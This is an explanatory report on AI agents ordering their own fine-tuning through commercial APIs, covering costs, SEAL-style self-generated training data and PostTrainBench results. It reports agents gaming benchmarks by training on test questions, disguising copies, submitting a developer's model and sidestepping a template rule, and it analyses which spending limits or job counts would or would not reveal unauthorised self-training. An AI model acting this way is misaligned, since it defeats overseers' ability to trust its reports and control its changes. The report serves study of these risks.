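# AI agents commissioning their own fine-tuning through commercial APIs

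## What it means for an agent to commission its own fine-tuning

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. An agent usually cannot access its weights directly, because the model runs on a company's servers and the agent's program only sends text to it and receives text back. But several companies sell fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset, through an interface that a customer's software can operate (a fine-tuning API). An agent commissions its own fine-tuning when it prepares training data, orders the training from such a company, and then runs on the resulting model or hands its work over to that model.

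A ban on agents editing their own weights may not cover an agent that pays a provider to fine-tune it, depending on how the ban is worded. The agent only writes text and spends money, while the provider's machines compute the new weights as they would for any paying customer. Restricting access to the weight files does not prevent this, because the customer never handles them. Whether anyone could enforce a ban that did cover the purchase depends on what the provider and the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) can see and refuse.

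### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announces a model of that name with 975 billion weights, trained on 45 trillion tokens (fragments of text, images, audio and video). Fine-tuning comes after this initial training and needs much less data, sometimes only a few dozen examples. According to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), the usual reasons for fine-tuning are to make a model better at one task or to make it cheaper to run, for instance by teaching a small model what a larger one already does well.

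Some services leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The common design is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a model has a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, W. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), so the layer uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, uses LoRA. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LoRA often gives lower quality than training all the weights, and that Thinking Machines Lab claims its version can come close to matching full training.

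Fine-tuning through paid services generally produces a second model and leaves the original in place. Adapters make this easy to see. An agent that "trains itself" through a provider has therefore ordered a modified copy of the model it runs on.

Providers sell three main methods of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and the answers the model should give. A shop might upload a hundred customer queries, each with a reply in the shop's style. Training then adjusts the model's weights until its replies resemble the examples.

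Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, so that answers like the better one become more likely relative to answers like the worse one. In an example about San Francisco weather from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the preferred answer describes morning clouds and gives a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F, while the rejected answer says only that it is not particularly cold. Together AI also sells this method, and its *Preference tuning* says that the model learns from the gap between two answers, whereas supervised training uses a single target. The customer can also choose how far the new model may drift from the old one. OpenAI lets customers set this with a number called beta, between 0 and 2, where lower values allow bigger changes in behaviour.

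Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores whatever the model under training produces. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review" and a short explanation. Half the score depends on choosing the right label, and the other half on another model's rating of the explanation. The service samples several answers to each question, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method can't work if the model never succeeds at the task, because there is nothing to reinforce.

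### One job, from the provider's side

OpenAI has documented its fine-tuning service in enough detail to follow a job from start to finish, but it is winding the service down and will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027.

Commissioning a fine-tuning job starts with an account. OpenAI issues the account holder an API key, a long secret string, and any program that attaches the key to a request acts for that account. The agent then uploads the training data as a text file with one example per line. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 well-made ones. The company sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples, though the right number varies considerably with the task. The upload returns an identifier for the file.

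A customer requests a fine-tuning job in a single message. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the message includes the name of the base model (the model from which training starts) and the identifier of the training file. It can also set the training method and details such as the number of passes through the data, up to 50. The base model may itself be the product of an earlier job, so a customer can train a model in successive rounds.

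OpenAI screens the training data automatically. For reinforcement jobs, at least, screening starts when the customer launches the job, not when the file arrives. Training then begins, and the customer's program can check its progress by requesting the job's status. OpenAI bills reinforcement jobs for time in the core training loop and for the tokens they use, but not for time in the queue or in safety evaluation.

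After training, and before the customer can use the new model, OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a threshold for how many answers must pass. If the model misses any threshold, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. If the model passes, the customer can call it by its own identifier, like any other OpenAI model.

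A person can do all this through a dashboard, but once the account is open, every step the customer takes can also be done with an ordinary API call. The job request has no field for whether a person or software wrote it. In Microsoft's (2026) example for its own cloud, a single web request with an API key starts a reinforcement fine-tuning job. An agent that can run commands and has a valid key can make the same request.

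Tool-makers have also packaged training instructions for agents. Anthropic's directory entry *Hugging Face Skills* lists 34,575 installs of a plug-in that lets the coding agent Claude Code train models on rented machines. That figure overstates the interest in training, since the plug-in also handles datasets, evaluations and many other tasks, but it does mean that many coding agents already have the instructions for a training job.

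### What the agent needs

To commission a fine-tuning job and use the result, an agent needs an account with the provider, money, training data, a base model that the provider allows customers to fine-tune, and a way to have the new model run in its place.

The operator normally provides the account and the money. An agent that calls paid models for its work may already hold a key, and whether that key can also order training depends on how the operator set it up. Training can cost very little. In Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), a tutorial from the company that hosts most openly published models, Claude Code trains a model of 0.6 billion weights on a machine that rents for about $0.75 an hour. The company rents out the machine and the agent supplies the training script, which is a looser arrangement than OpenAI's. The whole run is estimated to take 20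 minutes and cost 30 cents. For models of three to seven billion weights, Hugging Face suggests a budget of $15 to $40. At these prices, a spending limit would catch large or repeated jobs but miss a single small one.

A language model can easily write enough training data to meet the 10-example minimum. OpenAI's guide to its training methods includes a script in which gpt-4.1-mini, one of the company's smaller models, writes 500 pairs of customer-service replies, with one gushing and one curt reply in each pair. The script then orders preference training of gpt-4.1-mini on 400 of those pairs. Because a person wrote the script, the model supplied the data but did not commission the training. An agent that can write and run code could do both.

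The base model is a harder condition to meet because it depends on what the provider chooses to offer. A company may sell access to a model without offering to fine-tune it. An agent may therefore run on a model that no provider will fine-tune for it, but still be able to commission fine-tuning of another.

The last requirement is that the tuned model be put to use. The program around an agent has a setting that names the model to run, and the agent keeps running on its old weights until a person or program changes that setting. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling with a demonstration in which the model fine-tuned itself. When the training finished, the agent ran a script that registered the new weights and ended its turn. A supervisor program then restarted the agent on those weights, which would otherwise have stayed in storage.

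If the operator prevents the agent from changing which model it runs on, the agent cannot replace itself with the tuned model, even if every earlier step has succeeded. It can still delegate work to the tuned model by sending it requests by name, as it would any other model, and using the answers. To act independently, the tuned model would also need tools and a running program of its own.

### Which model, and with whose permission

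In the Inkling demonstration, the agent trained the model it was running on. A user asked it to fine-tune itself to never use the letter e, and then to switch to the updated version. The agent wrote the training data and a scoring rule (ten points for an answer with no e, zero otherwise), ran the job on Tinker, and reported success after about 27 minutes. This is quite good evidence that an agent can go from a request in plain English to operating on new weights, but weak evidence about harder goals, because it was a company's showcase with a toy objective and a test the agent wrote itself.

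*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 plans the work, gathers data and tunes small Qwen and Llama models through Tinker. Claude's own weights do not change. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 5.3% to 72.6% over six rounds of training. Most of that gain came early, from teaching the model the answer format.

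A model trained by an agent counts as a successor only if it takes over the agent's own work or aims. Pioneer Agent's small models do narrow tasks for a customer, so they show that an agent can carry out the training, but not that any agent has replaced itself. The distinction also matters for rules, because a ban on an agent altering itself would not, read literally, cover an agent that trains a different model to take its place. An agent can also train a successor when its own model can't be fine-tuned.

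Permission is separate from the choice of model. The Inkling agent and Pioneer Agent each delivered a tuned model because someone had asked for one. The user has more control in Hugging Face's tutorial, where the agent presents the configuration and estimated cost and waits for approval before submitting anything.

The case is less clear when an agent has a goal and a budget but no list of approved means. Suppose an operator tells an agent to reduce the error rate of a customer-support service. Ordering a fine-tuning job is a sensible way to do that, but the operator may never have considered whether to allow it. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to this for personal assistants. It trains the assistant's own model in the cloud whenever the user appears to be away, based on set sleeping hours, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in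 the user's calendar, and then swaps in the new weights. The user configures the system once and does not approve each update. However, a scheduling program makes the decision to train, not the assistant's model, so the user has delegated a routine rather than a judgement about whether to train.

An agent acts without permission when the operator has forbidden the job, or when no fair reading of the agent's instructions would include it. None of these four systems did so. A provider would have trouble recognising an unauthorised job, because it could arrive from the operator's usual account with a valid key and a well-formed data file, just as an authorised one would. The request doesn't show whether the agent had the operator's permission unless one of the people involved arranges for it to.

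## Models that write their own training data

An agent benefits from ordering a fine-tuning job only if the data it uploads makes the tuned model better at something. Developers have trained models on model-written text for years. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier methods. In one, a model writes its own instructions and answers to get better at following instructions. In the other, a model fine-tunes on its own written reasoning. More recently, researchers have trained models to write better training data, and their work provides some of the most direct measurements of how much a model can gain from fine-tuning on its own text.

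### How SEAL works

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, 2025) presents a system called SEAL. The model reads new material and writes a self-edit, which is training data for its own next update, sometimes with training settings attached. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, and an outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that work better.

Suppose the new material is a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of construction. In the inner loop, the model might write that work on the bridge began in about 1924, along with other statements that follow from the passage. SEAL then fine-tunes the model on these statements:

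θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the model's weights before the update, θ′ is its weights afterwards, SE is the self-edit, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. In SEAL, the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop turns the result into a reward, r. The reward is 1 if the updated model does better on the questions than the model did before the update, and 0 if it doesn't. For the experiment with passages, Zweiger and colleagues were stricter and rewarded only the best of the self-edits written for each passage. The outer loop then changes the model's weights to reduce this quantity:

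L(θ) ≈ −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

There are N passages and M self-edits for each. Cᵢ is the i-th passage, SEᵢⱼ is the j-th self-edit written for it, and p is the probability that the model with weights θ generates SEᵢⱼ given Cᵢ. Reducing L makes the rewarded self-edits more probable. Self-edits with a reward of 0 add nothing to the sum, so the outer loop amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rewarded ones.

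Zweiger and colleagues first tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), but training was unstable. They switched to a simpler method called ReST-EM, which samples several self-edits, discards the ones that fail, and trains the model to imitate the rest. Each round needs new samples because a self-edit's value depends on the weights it is applied to, and a score obtained with an earlier version of the model may be wrong for the current one.

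The simpler method also makes SEAL easier to reproduce through a fine-tuning API, because every change to the weights, in both loops, is now a supervised fine-tuning job. A customer only needs to be able to upload text, receive a tuned model and test it. Zweiger and colleagues ran SEAL directly on GPUs, so their results are not a test of a commercial service.

### Learning facts from a passage

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions about them. The model could understand the passages when given them, but could not reliably answer the questions without them. In each of two training rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Zweiger and colleagues trained and tested a copy of the model three times on each self-edit, to reduce the effect of chance, and then trained the model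 on the best self-edit for each passage. The final test used 974 questions about 200 other passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers.

The experiments used two arrangements. In one, the model learned a single passage and then answered questions about it. In the other, it learned all 200 passages in one training run and then answered all the questions.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
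|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's main result is a rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. The lower figure is the score after training on the raw passage, which barely helped. Of the 13.5 points gained, 6.2 came from asking the model to write out what the passage implied, and 7.3 came from reinforcement learning.

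Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL's data beat data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With one passage at a time, the lead is only 0.7 points, which is too small to rely on because chance alone can easily move a score on 974 questions by 1.6 points. The 4.4-point lead with 200 passages is more reliable. However, the small model had been trained on this exact task for two rounds, while GPT-4.1 had only been prompted.

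The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model, before any reinforcement learning, to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications, accuracy reached 49.4%, above SEAL's 47.0%. Two rounds of reinforcement learning with the rewriting prompt raised it to 55.6%. Two rounds added between 6 and 11 points for four of the five prompts they tried, and 2.5 points for the fifth. So reinforcement learning helps, but a model with a good prompt can write useful training data for itself without it.

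### Choosing the training settings for puzzles

The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, such as "reflect the shape", and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has only one billion weights.

Here the self-edit was a short list of choices that software then carried out, and the model wrote no new examples itself. The model chose whether to add altered copies of the examples (e.g. rotated, flipped or resized), how large the training steps should be, how many times to go through the data, and whether to learn from all the text or only from the answers. It wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues trained it to imitate the ones that led to a correct solution.

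They then gave it eight new puzzles and let it write five self-edits for each. The tuned models solved the puzzle in 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5%). Without the reinforcement learning, they solved it in 8 of 40 (20%), and without any fine-tuning the model solved none.

The rise from 20% to 72.5% is large, but the test was narrow. Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles that this small model could solve with good training settings, and human-designed settings solved all of them. Five attempts at the same puzzle are also weaker evidence than attempts at five different puzzles. The experiment shows that a very small model can learn to choose sensible training settings where such settings are known to exist, but it provides little evidence of how well such a model could do on ARC as a whole.

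### Forgetting, computing time and the need for answers

An agent that keeps improving itself would need many updates in a row, and SEAL does not handle these well. Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in sequence, retesting it after each update on all the passages it had already learned. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though the model did not collapse completely. SEAL included nothing to prevent forgetting, so a better method might retain more. But an agent that orders successive fine-tuning jobs, each starting from the last tuned model, would probably lose some of its earlier learning.

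SEAL is also slow. Most reinforcement learning for language models can score an answer by running a second model once or by checking the answer against a known solution. SEAL has to fine-tune and test a model to score each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round required 750 of these trials (50 passages with five self-edits each, and three trials per self-edit) and took about six hours on two high-end H100 GPUs.

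The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which an agent working on its operator's documents would rarely have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view. People would then not have to supply the answers, but a model that misread the passage could repeat the mistake in its answers and be rewarded for learning it.

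### Letting the model design the recipe

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) let the model decide what kind of training data to write, a choice people had made in SEAL's passage experiment. The model wrote a recipe containing the training settings and an instruction for turning any passage into training data. The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before answering, because earlier Qwen models and those without reasoning often failed to produce usable recipes.

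In each round, the model proposed five recipes and applied each one three times to each of 50 passages, for 15 self-edits per passage and 750 trial updates in total. One version of the system had no memory of earlier recipes except what training had left in the weights. The other kept an archive and showed the model the two best and two worst recipes so far. Cheong and colleagues started the archive with recipes from the SEAL work, including the best ones devised by people.

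Without the archive, the model made little progress. Its accuracy on 200 test passages went from 26.3% to 28.7% over four rounds of training, about the same as SEAL's "list the implications" prompt in the same setup. Its recipes drifted towards metaphors, if-then statements and paradoxes. One was to write sentences of the form "X is both A and not A", which seems poorly suited to memorising facts about a passage.

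With the archive, the model's first test recipe set the training steps too large, which damaged the tuned models so badly that they scored 4.4%. Bad recipes from the same round then went into the archive as examples to avoid, and accuracy recovered to 39.5% after one round of training and 45.1% after two. It then fell to 36.5% by the end.

The best human recipe, which rewrites the passage in a few different ways, scored 50.3% before any training, but fell to 45.6% after two rounds and 40.7% after four. The model's own recipe came close to the human one in the second round partly because the human one had declined. Judged only by score, the best choice for an agent in this experiment was to use the published human recipe and skip the training rounds.

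The model also stopped exploring. Cheong and colleagues measured how similar the five recipes in each round were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the archive, the similarity of the instructions rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and the training settings became identical. Without it, similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.93. They attribute this to the imitation step, in which a recipe that does slightly better than the others supplies most of the examples for the next round, so the model writes more recipes like it. The archive made this worse by showing the model the same two human recipes every time. By the end, the model mostly wrote blends of the two, with several paraphrases followed by a list of implications.

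The model never displaced those two human recipes from the top of the archive, but its scores are not directly comparable with theirs. The recipes' recorded scores came from SEAL's original experiment, which used a different model and included the passage in the training data. Cheong and colleagues left the passage out to measure the effect of the model's own text, and they also changed the model that graded the answers. Under these conditions, SEAL's "implications" prompt scored about 20% before training, compared with 39.7% in the original experiment.

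### Later work and larger models

Some researchers now calculate how training data should change, instead of trying out data and keeping what works. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses metagradients, which estimate how a property of the finished model would change if the training data changed slightly, to find out how precisely synthetic data can produce a chosen property in a model trained on it. The same paper describes MASS, a system by Kaya and Rui (2026), in which a model writes its own practice data when given a new task and a metagradient helps to improve that data. Metagradient methods are harder to run through a fine-tuning API than SEAL is, because they require information from inside the training run, which a service that takes a file and returns a tuned model doesn't supply.

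Other work addresses variety, where Cheong and colleagues' system failed. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* prompts a model with different problem-solving approaches to get several different answers to each training question. Training the model on these answers before reinforcement learning makes the reinforcement learning work better. People chose the approaches in advance, which may be why the answers stayed varied.

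In the setting shared by SEAL and the work of Cheong and colleagues, a model's own data helps it learn, but its own recipes have not yet beaten the best human one. Both results come from models with eight billion weights or fewer, and today's leading models are far more capable. Cheong and colleagues suspect that both designing a recipe and carrying it out may be too much for a model of that size. A much stronger model might improve on the one-line human prompt that these smaller models did not beat.

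### When one model teaches another

In SEAL, the same model writes the data and learns from it. Zweiger and colleagues also describe, but did not build, a version with two models. A teacher model would write the self-edits, a student model would train on them, and the teacher's reward would depend on how much the student improved.

Their comparison with GPT-4.1 comes close to it, however, except that GPT-4.1 was not trained to write such data. GPT-4.1 wrote the data, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on it reached 46.3% accuracy on questions about the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. An agent can therefore write effective training data for a different model, as it would have to do to make a successor, although answering questions about a passage is far simpler than taking over an agent's work. Model-written data can also pass on traits that nobody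 intended to teach.

### What a round would cost on a commercial service

An agent that repeated one of Cheong and colleagues' rounds, with its 750 trial updates, through a commercial provider would need very little training text. With the best human recipe, a self-edit had about 2,400 characters before any training, or roughly 600 tokens. Providers that charge per token bill for every pass through the data, as Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* (2025) explains. Ten passes would use 6,000 tokens per trial, or 4.5 million tokens over 750 trials.

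Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training for Qwen3-8B, the model in this experiment, at $0.44 per million tokens, so the 750 updates would cost about $2. The model also has to write the self-edits and answer the test questions, at $0.60 per million tokens. If each self-edit takes 2,000 tokens including the reasoning, and each trial involves five questions answered three times at 500 tokens an answer, that adds a little over $4. The round would cost $6 to $7, not counting storage or the model that marks the answers. The token counts for reasoning are guesses, but a total five times higher would still be only about $30.

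The same round would cost far more at Together AI, which charges at least $4 per fine-tuning job, with exceptions for some models. The round's 750 separate jobs would cost $3,000, because each is so small that the minimum charge would apply almost regardless of the rate per token. Together AI also charges by the minute to host a tuned model on its own endpoint, so testing the models that way would cost extra.

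A customer can also rent machines, as in Hugging Face's tutorial. Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains mostly open-weight models, charges $8 an hour for an H100. SEAL's round of 750 trials used two H100s for about six hours, which would cost about $96 at that rate.

How visible the round would be depends on how the service divides the work. At Together AI, it would appear on the jobs dashboard as 750 entries, each with a token count and price. A customer comparing training settings might reasonably run dozens of jobs, but anyone who looked would easily notice hundreds of tiny ones from one account within a day or so. A spending limit of $100 would stop the agent after 25 jobs.

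The same limit would have no effect on Tinker, Thinking Machines' service, where the whole round would cost less than $10. An overseer there would have to count training runs instead. Each trial starts from the original model with a new adapter, and 750 new adapters in a short time is unusual even if the bill is small. On rented machines, the provider's records might not include that count. The bill would show 12 GPU-hours, which could also be one ordinary training run. Only the customer's own program would show the individual trials, and the operator could log them there.

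These warning signs also apply only to an agent searching for better ways to write data. SEAL's untrained model improved from 33.5% to 49.4% without any search, by rewriting each passage in a few different ways. An agent that used this method on one document would need a single job of about 6,000 training tokens. The job would cost well under a cent at Thinking Machines' price or $4 at Together AI's minimum, and a provider could not distinguish it from an ordinary customer's first experiment by counting jobs.

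## Agents that run a fine-tuning job from start to finish

In SEAL, the model wrote training data or chose settings, and software written by people did the rest. An agent that commissions its own fine-tuning has to find or write the data, choose the settings, start the training, test the result and decide whether to try again. In 2026 several research groups measured how well agents do this, usually by giving an agent a small model, a machine to train it on and a deadline.

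### Ten hours and one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small open-weight model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent received no training code, data or settings and could not ask anyone for help. The rules barred it from training on the test questions, editing the test script, or submitting anything except a tuned version of the model it started with.

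The four models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, where the number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. Each had been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained further to act as an assistant. The assistant versions that their developers publish served as the standard of comparison. The four models and seven tests made 28 combinations, and the leading agents attempted each one three times.

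In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Before fine-tuning, the model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried first. The agent searched the web for programming datasets, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove HumanEval's own problems. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, timed out after nearly six hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed the training. The tuned model failed to load until the agent downloaded a missing configuration file. It then solved 28.7% of the problems, and 37.3% after another round of training on 30,000 examples. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 for Opus 4.5, plus up to about $30 for the GPU.

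Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, with 23.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 21.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 21.4%. The untrained models averaged 7.5% and the developers' versions 51.1%, so the best agent closed a little over a third of the gap. The overall score counts a test for more if the developers' own training gained less on it. If dᵢ is the developers' score on test i and uᵢ is the untrained models' score, the test's share of the total is:

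sᵢ = [1/(dᵢ − uᵢ)] / Σⱼ [1/(dⱼ − uⱼ)]

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
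| Health advice (HealthBench-Easy) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Overall | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The agents look less impressive against the second column of scores, where the same models reached 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from function calling, which means writing a correctly formed request to another piece of software. Its gain there adds about 5.5 points to the overall score, while its results on the other six tests together subtract about half a point. Rank and colleagues explain that untrained models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, which a competent agent can fix with simple supervised fine-tuning. They expect agents to get from 7.5% to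 around 30% fairly easily this way, and to find further progress much harder.

An agent can fine-tune a model to outperform the developer's own version on a narrow skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the developer's version. But Google trained its version for many uses, while the agent trained only for function calling. The 89% also warrants caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max used the function-calling test's own questions as training data in some of its other runs. On the science test, an agent scored 33% with Gemma-3-4B and Google's version scored 31%, but chance alone could explain a two-point difference on 448 questions.

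### Newer models

Scores rose quickly among Anthropic's models, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5 two months later and then 23.2% for Opus 4.6. Scores for OpenAI's models stayed close to 20%, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 19.7%, GPT-5.2 at 21.4% and GPT-5.4 at 20.2%.

An agent's score also depends on the program that runs the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own program but 7.7% in OpenCode, which can run models from many companies. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, which charts the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists the program used for each result.

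Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so these scores are best read as a minimum for today's agents. Scores for the newest models may also be harder to interpret, because a low score could reflect a model's safeguards more than its skill. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8.

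### How runs went wrong, and how it showed

Many of Qwen3 Max's runs failed, ending within three hours without a usable model. Other runs stopped early with a poor model. Agents that Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours often quit before the tenth hour.

Cheating was harder to spot. A separate AI system, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, checked the code from each run for forbidden data or models, and flagged runs received only the untrained model's score. Among the agents added later in the study, this system flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents, including 12 in Opus 4.6's 84 runs.

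The most common form of cheating was to train on the test's questions. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 science questions ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's tuned version instead and admitted it in a note in the script. Opus 4.6 once disguised copied questions with superficial changes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted a rule against using the test's OpenAI key to generate training data, then broke it about four and a half hours later, after repeated failures.

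Gemini 3 Pro got the test script to use a different chat template without editing the script. A chat model takes its input in a fixed template, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The agent had trained SmolLM3-3B on creative writing with one template, then found that the test script used a different one for SmolLM models. It changed the tuned model's configuration file to identify it as a Qwen2 model, so the script chose another template. The rules prohibited changes to the script and its templates, and the agent edited neither. Rank and colleagues knew about the configuration change because the agent mentioned it in its final message.

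The link Rank and colleagues see between capability and rule-breaking looks weak in their own results. The best agent also broke the rules most often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, and GPT-5.3 Codex had only one substantive flag. The judge can also miss violations or flag acceptable behavior.

The judge could read the agent's scripts and comments, whereas a fine-tuning provider normally receives only the finished data file. The provider might recognise questions from a well-known test, but it would not see the agent's stated reason for including them. The operator can log the agent's reasoning and scripts, and has more to lose than the provider if the agent reports a false improvement and the operator deploys the tuned model.

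### Health questions written by Claude

Most agents used public datasets for training, but some wrote their own examples. For the health test, Opus 4.5 invented patients' messages such as "I've been having headaches for the past few days", wrote replies to them, and used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4B.

Fine-tuning APIs accept this kind of file, and no person wrote any of it. Rank and colleagues do not report how much the examples helped. Across all its health runs in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 averaged 8.9%, slightly below the untrained models' 9.5%. The case shows that an agent will write its own training data without anyone suggesting it, but provides no evidence that the data was good.

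### Four systems built for the job

The agents in PostTrainBench were general coding agents, but other groups built systems specifically to train models. *FT-Dojo* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set 13 tasks in mathematics, patent examination, chemistry, finance and answering questions about tables, and introduced a system called FT-Agent to do them. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents written procedures for training and tested the agents on PostTrainBench. Atreja and colleagues built Pioneer Agent both to train small models from a task description and to repair models already in use. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) let an agent choose between rewriting the program around a model and training the model itself.

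| System | Model running the job | Model trained | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Task, pool of raw data, training tools, test |
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The four PostTrainBench models | Task, written procedures, training software, test |
| Pioneer Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and GLiNER2, a small text classifier | Task description, or a model in use with its errors marked |
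| SIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Task description and a program that scores the results |

None of these agents trained the model it runs on. The first three systems trained models of eight billion weights or fewer, while SIA trained an open-weight OpenAI model with roughly 120 billion weights.

FT-Agent had 12 hours, one GPU and at most 2,000 training examples per task. It chose data from a shared pool and used other OpenAI models to help clean it and write more examples. Before each full training run, it tried the settings on a small sample to catch errors. It got the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks, ahead of experienced human practitioners and a general coding agent with the same tools.

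The comparison with people is not very informative, because the practitioners used only rule-based data cleaning and manual tuning, and their models did worse than the untuned one on seven tasks. Li and colleagues also emphasise that only FT-Agent scored above zero in competition mathematics. Its score was 13.3%, or two correct answers out of 15.

Two of FT-Agent's runs show what it could and could not do. In a task on editing molecules, its first model scored 2% because of a corrupted vocabulary. The agent fixed the data format, used chemistry software to discard invalid molecules, trained for longer, and reached 56%. In a task on finding the relevant paragraph of a patent, the model was overfitting: it learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The agent never identified the overfitting. It tried one standard technique after another, and the score fell to 8% at one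 point and had not improved after seven rounds.

Yu and colleagues' written procedures covered data preparation, training, testing, and planning with a log of past attempts. They raised GPT-5.4's PostTrainBench score from 23.2% to 26.9%. The same model had scored 20.2% in Rank and colleagues' tests, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, so the 3.7-point gain could be partly chance. Stronger evidence is that the procedures helped in all three set-ups and that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weakest agent, improved most, from 12.1% to 19.6%. Human know-how in a text file seems to make up for some of what an agent lacks, and anyone can give an agent such a file.

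Pioneer Agent tries to avoid damaging what a model already does well, which matters most when customers are using it. The system treats a training attempt as a combination π of data, settings and form of supervision, and looks for

π* = arg max f(π), subject to r(π) ≤ 2

where f is the score on a validation set and r is the number of previously correct answers that the new model gets wrong. When Atreja and colleagues simulated models in use with increasingly unreliable records of their errors, the system improved or preserved performance in all seven scenarios. Simply retraining on the errors lowered scores by up to 43 points. In one trial it raised a model's accuracy at recognising what customers wanted from 84.9% to 99.3%, although Atreja and colleagues had built that trial from public test data.

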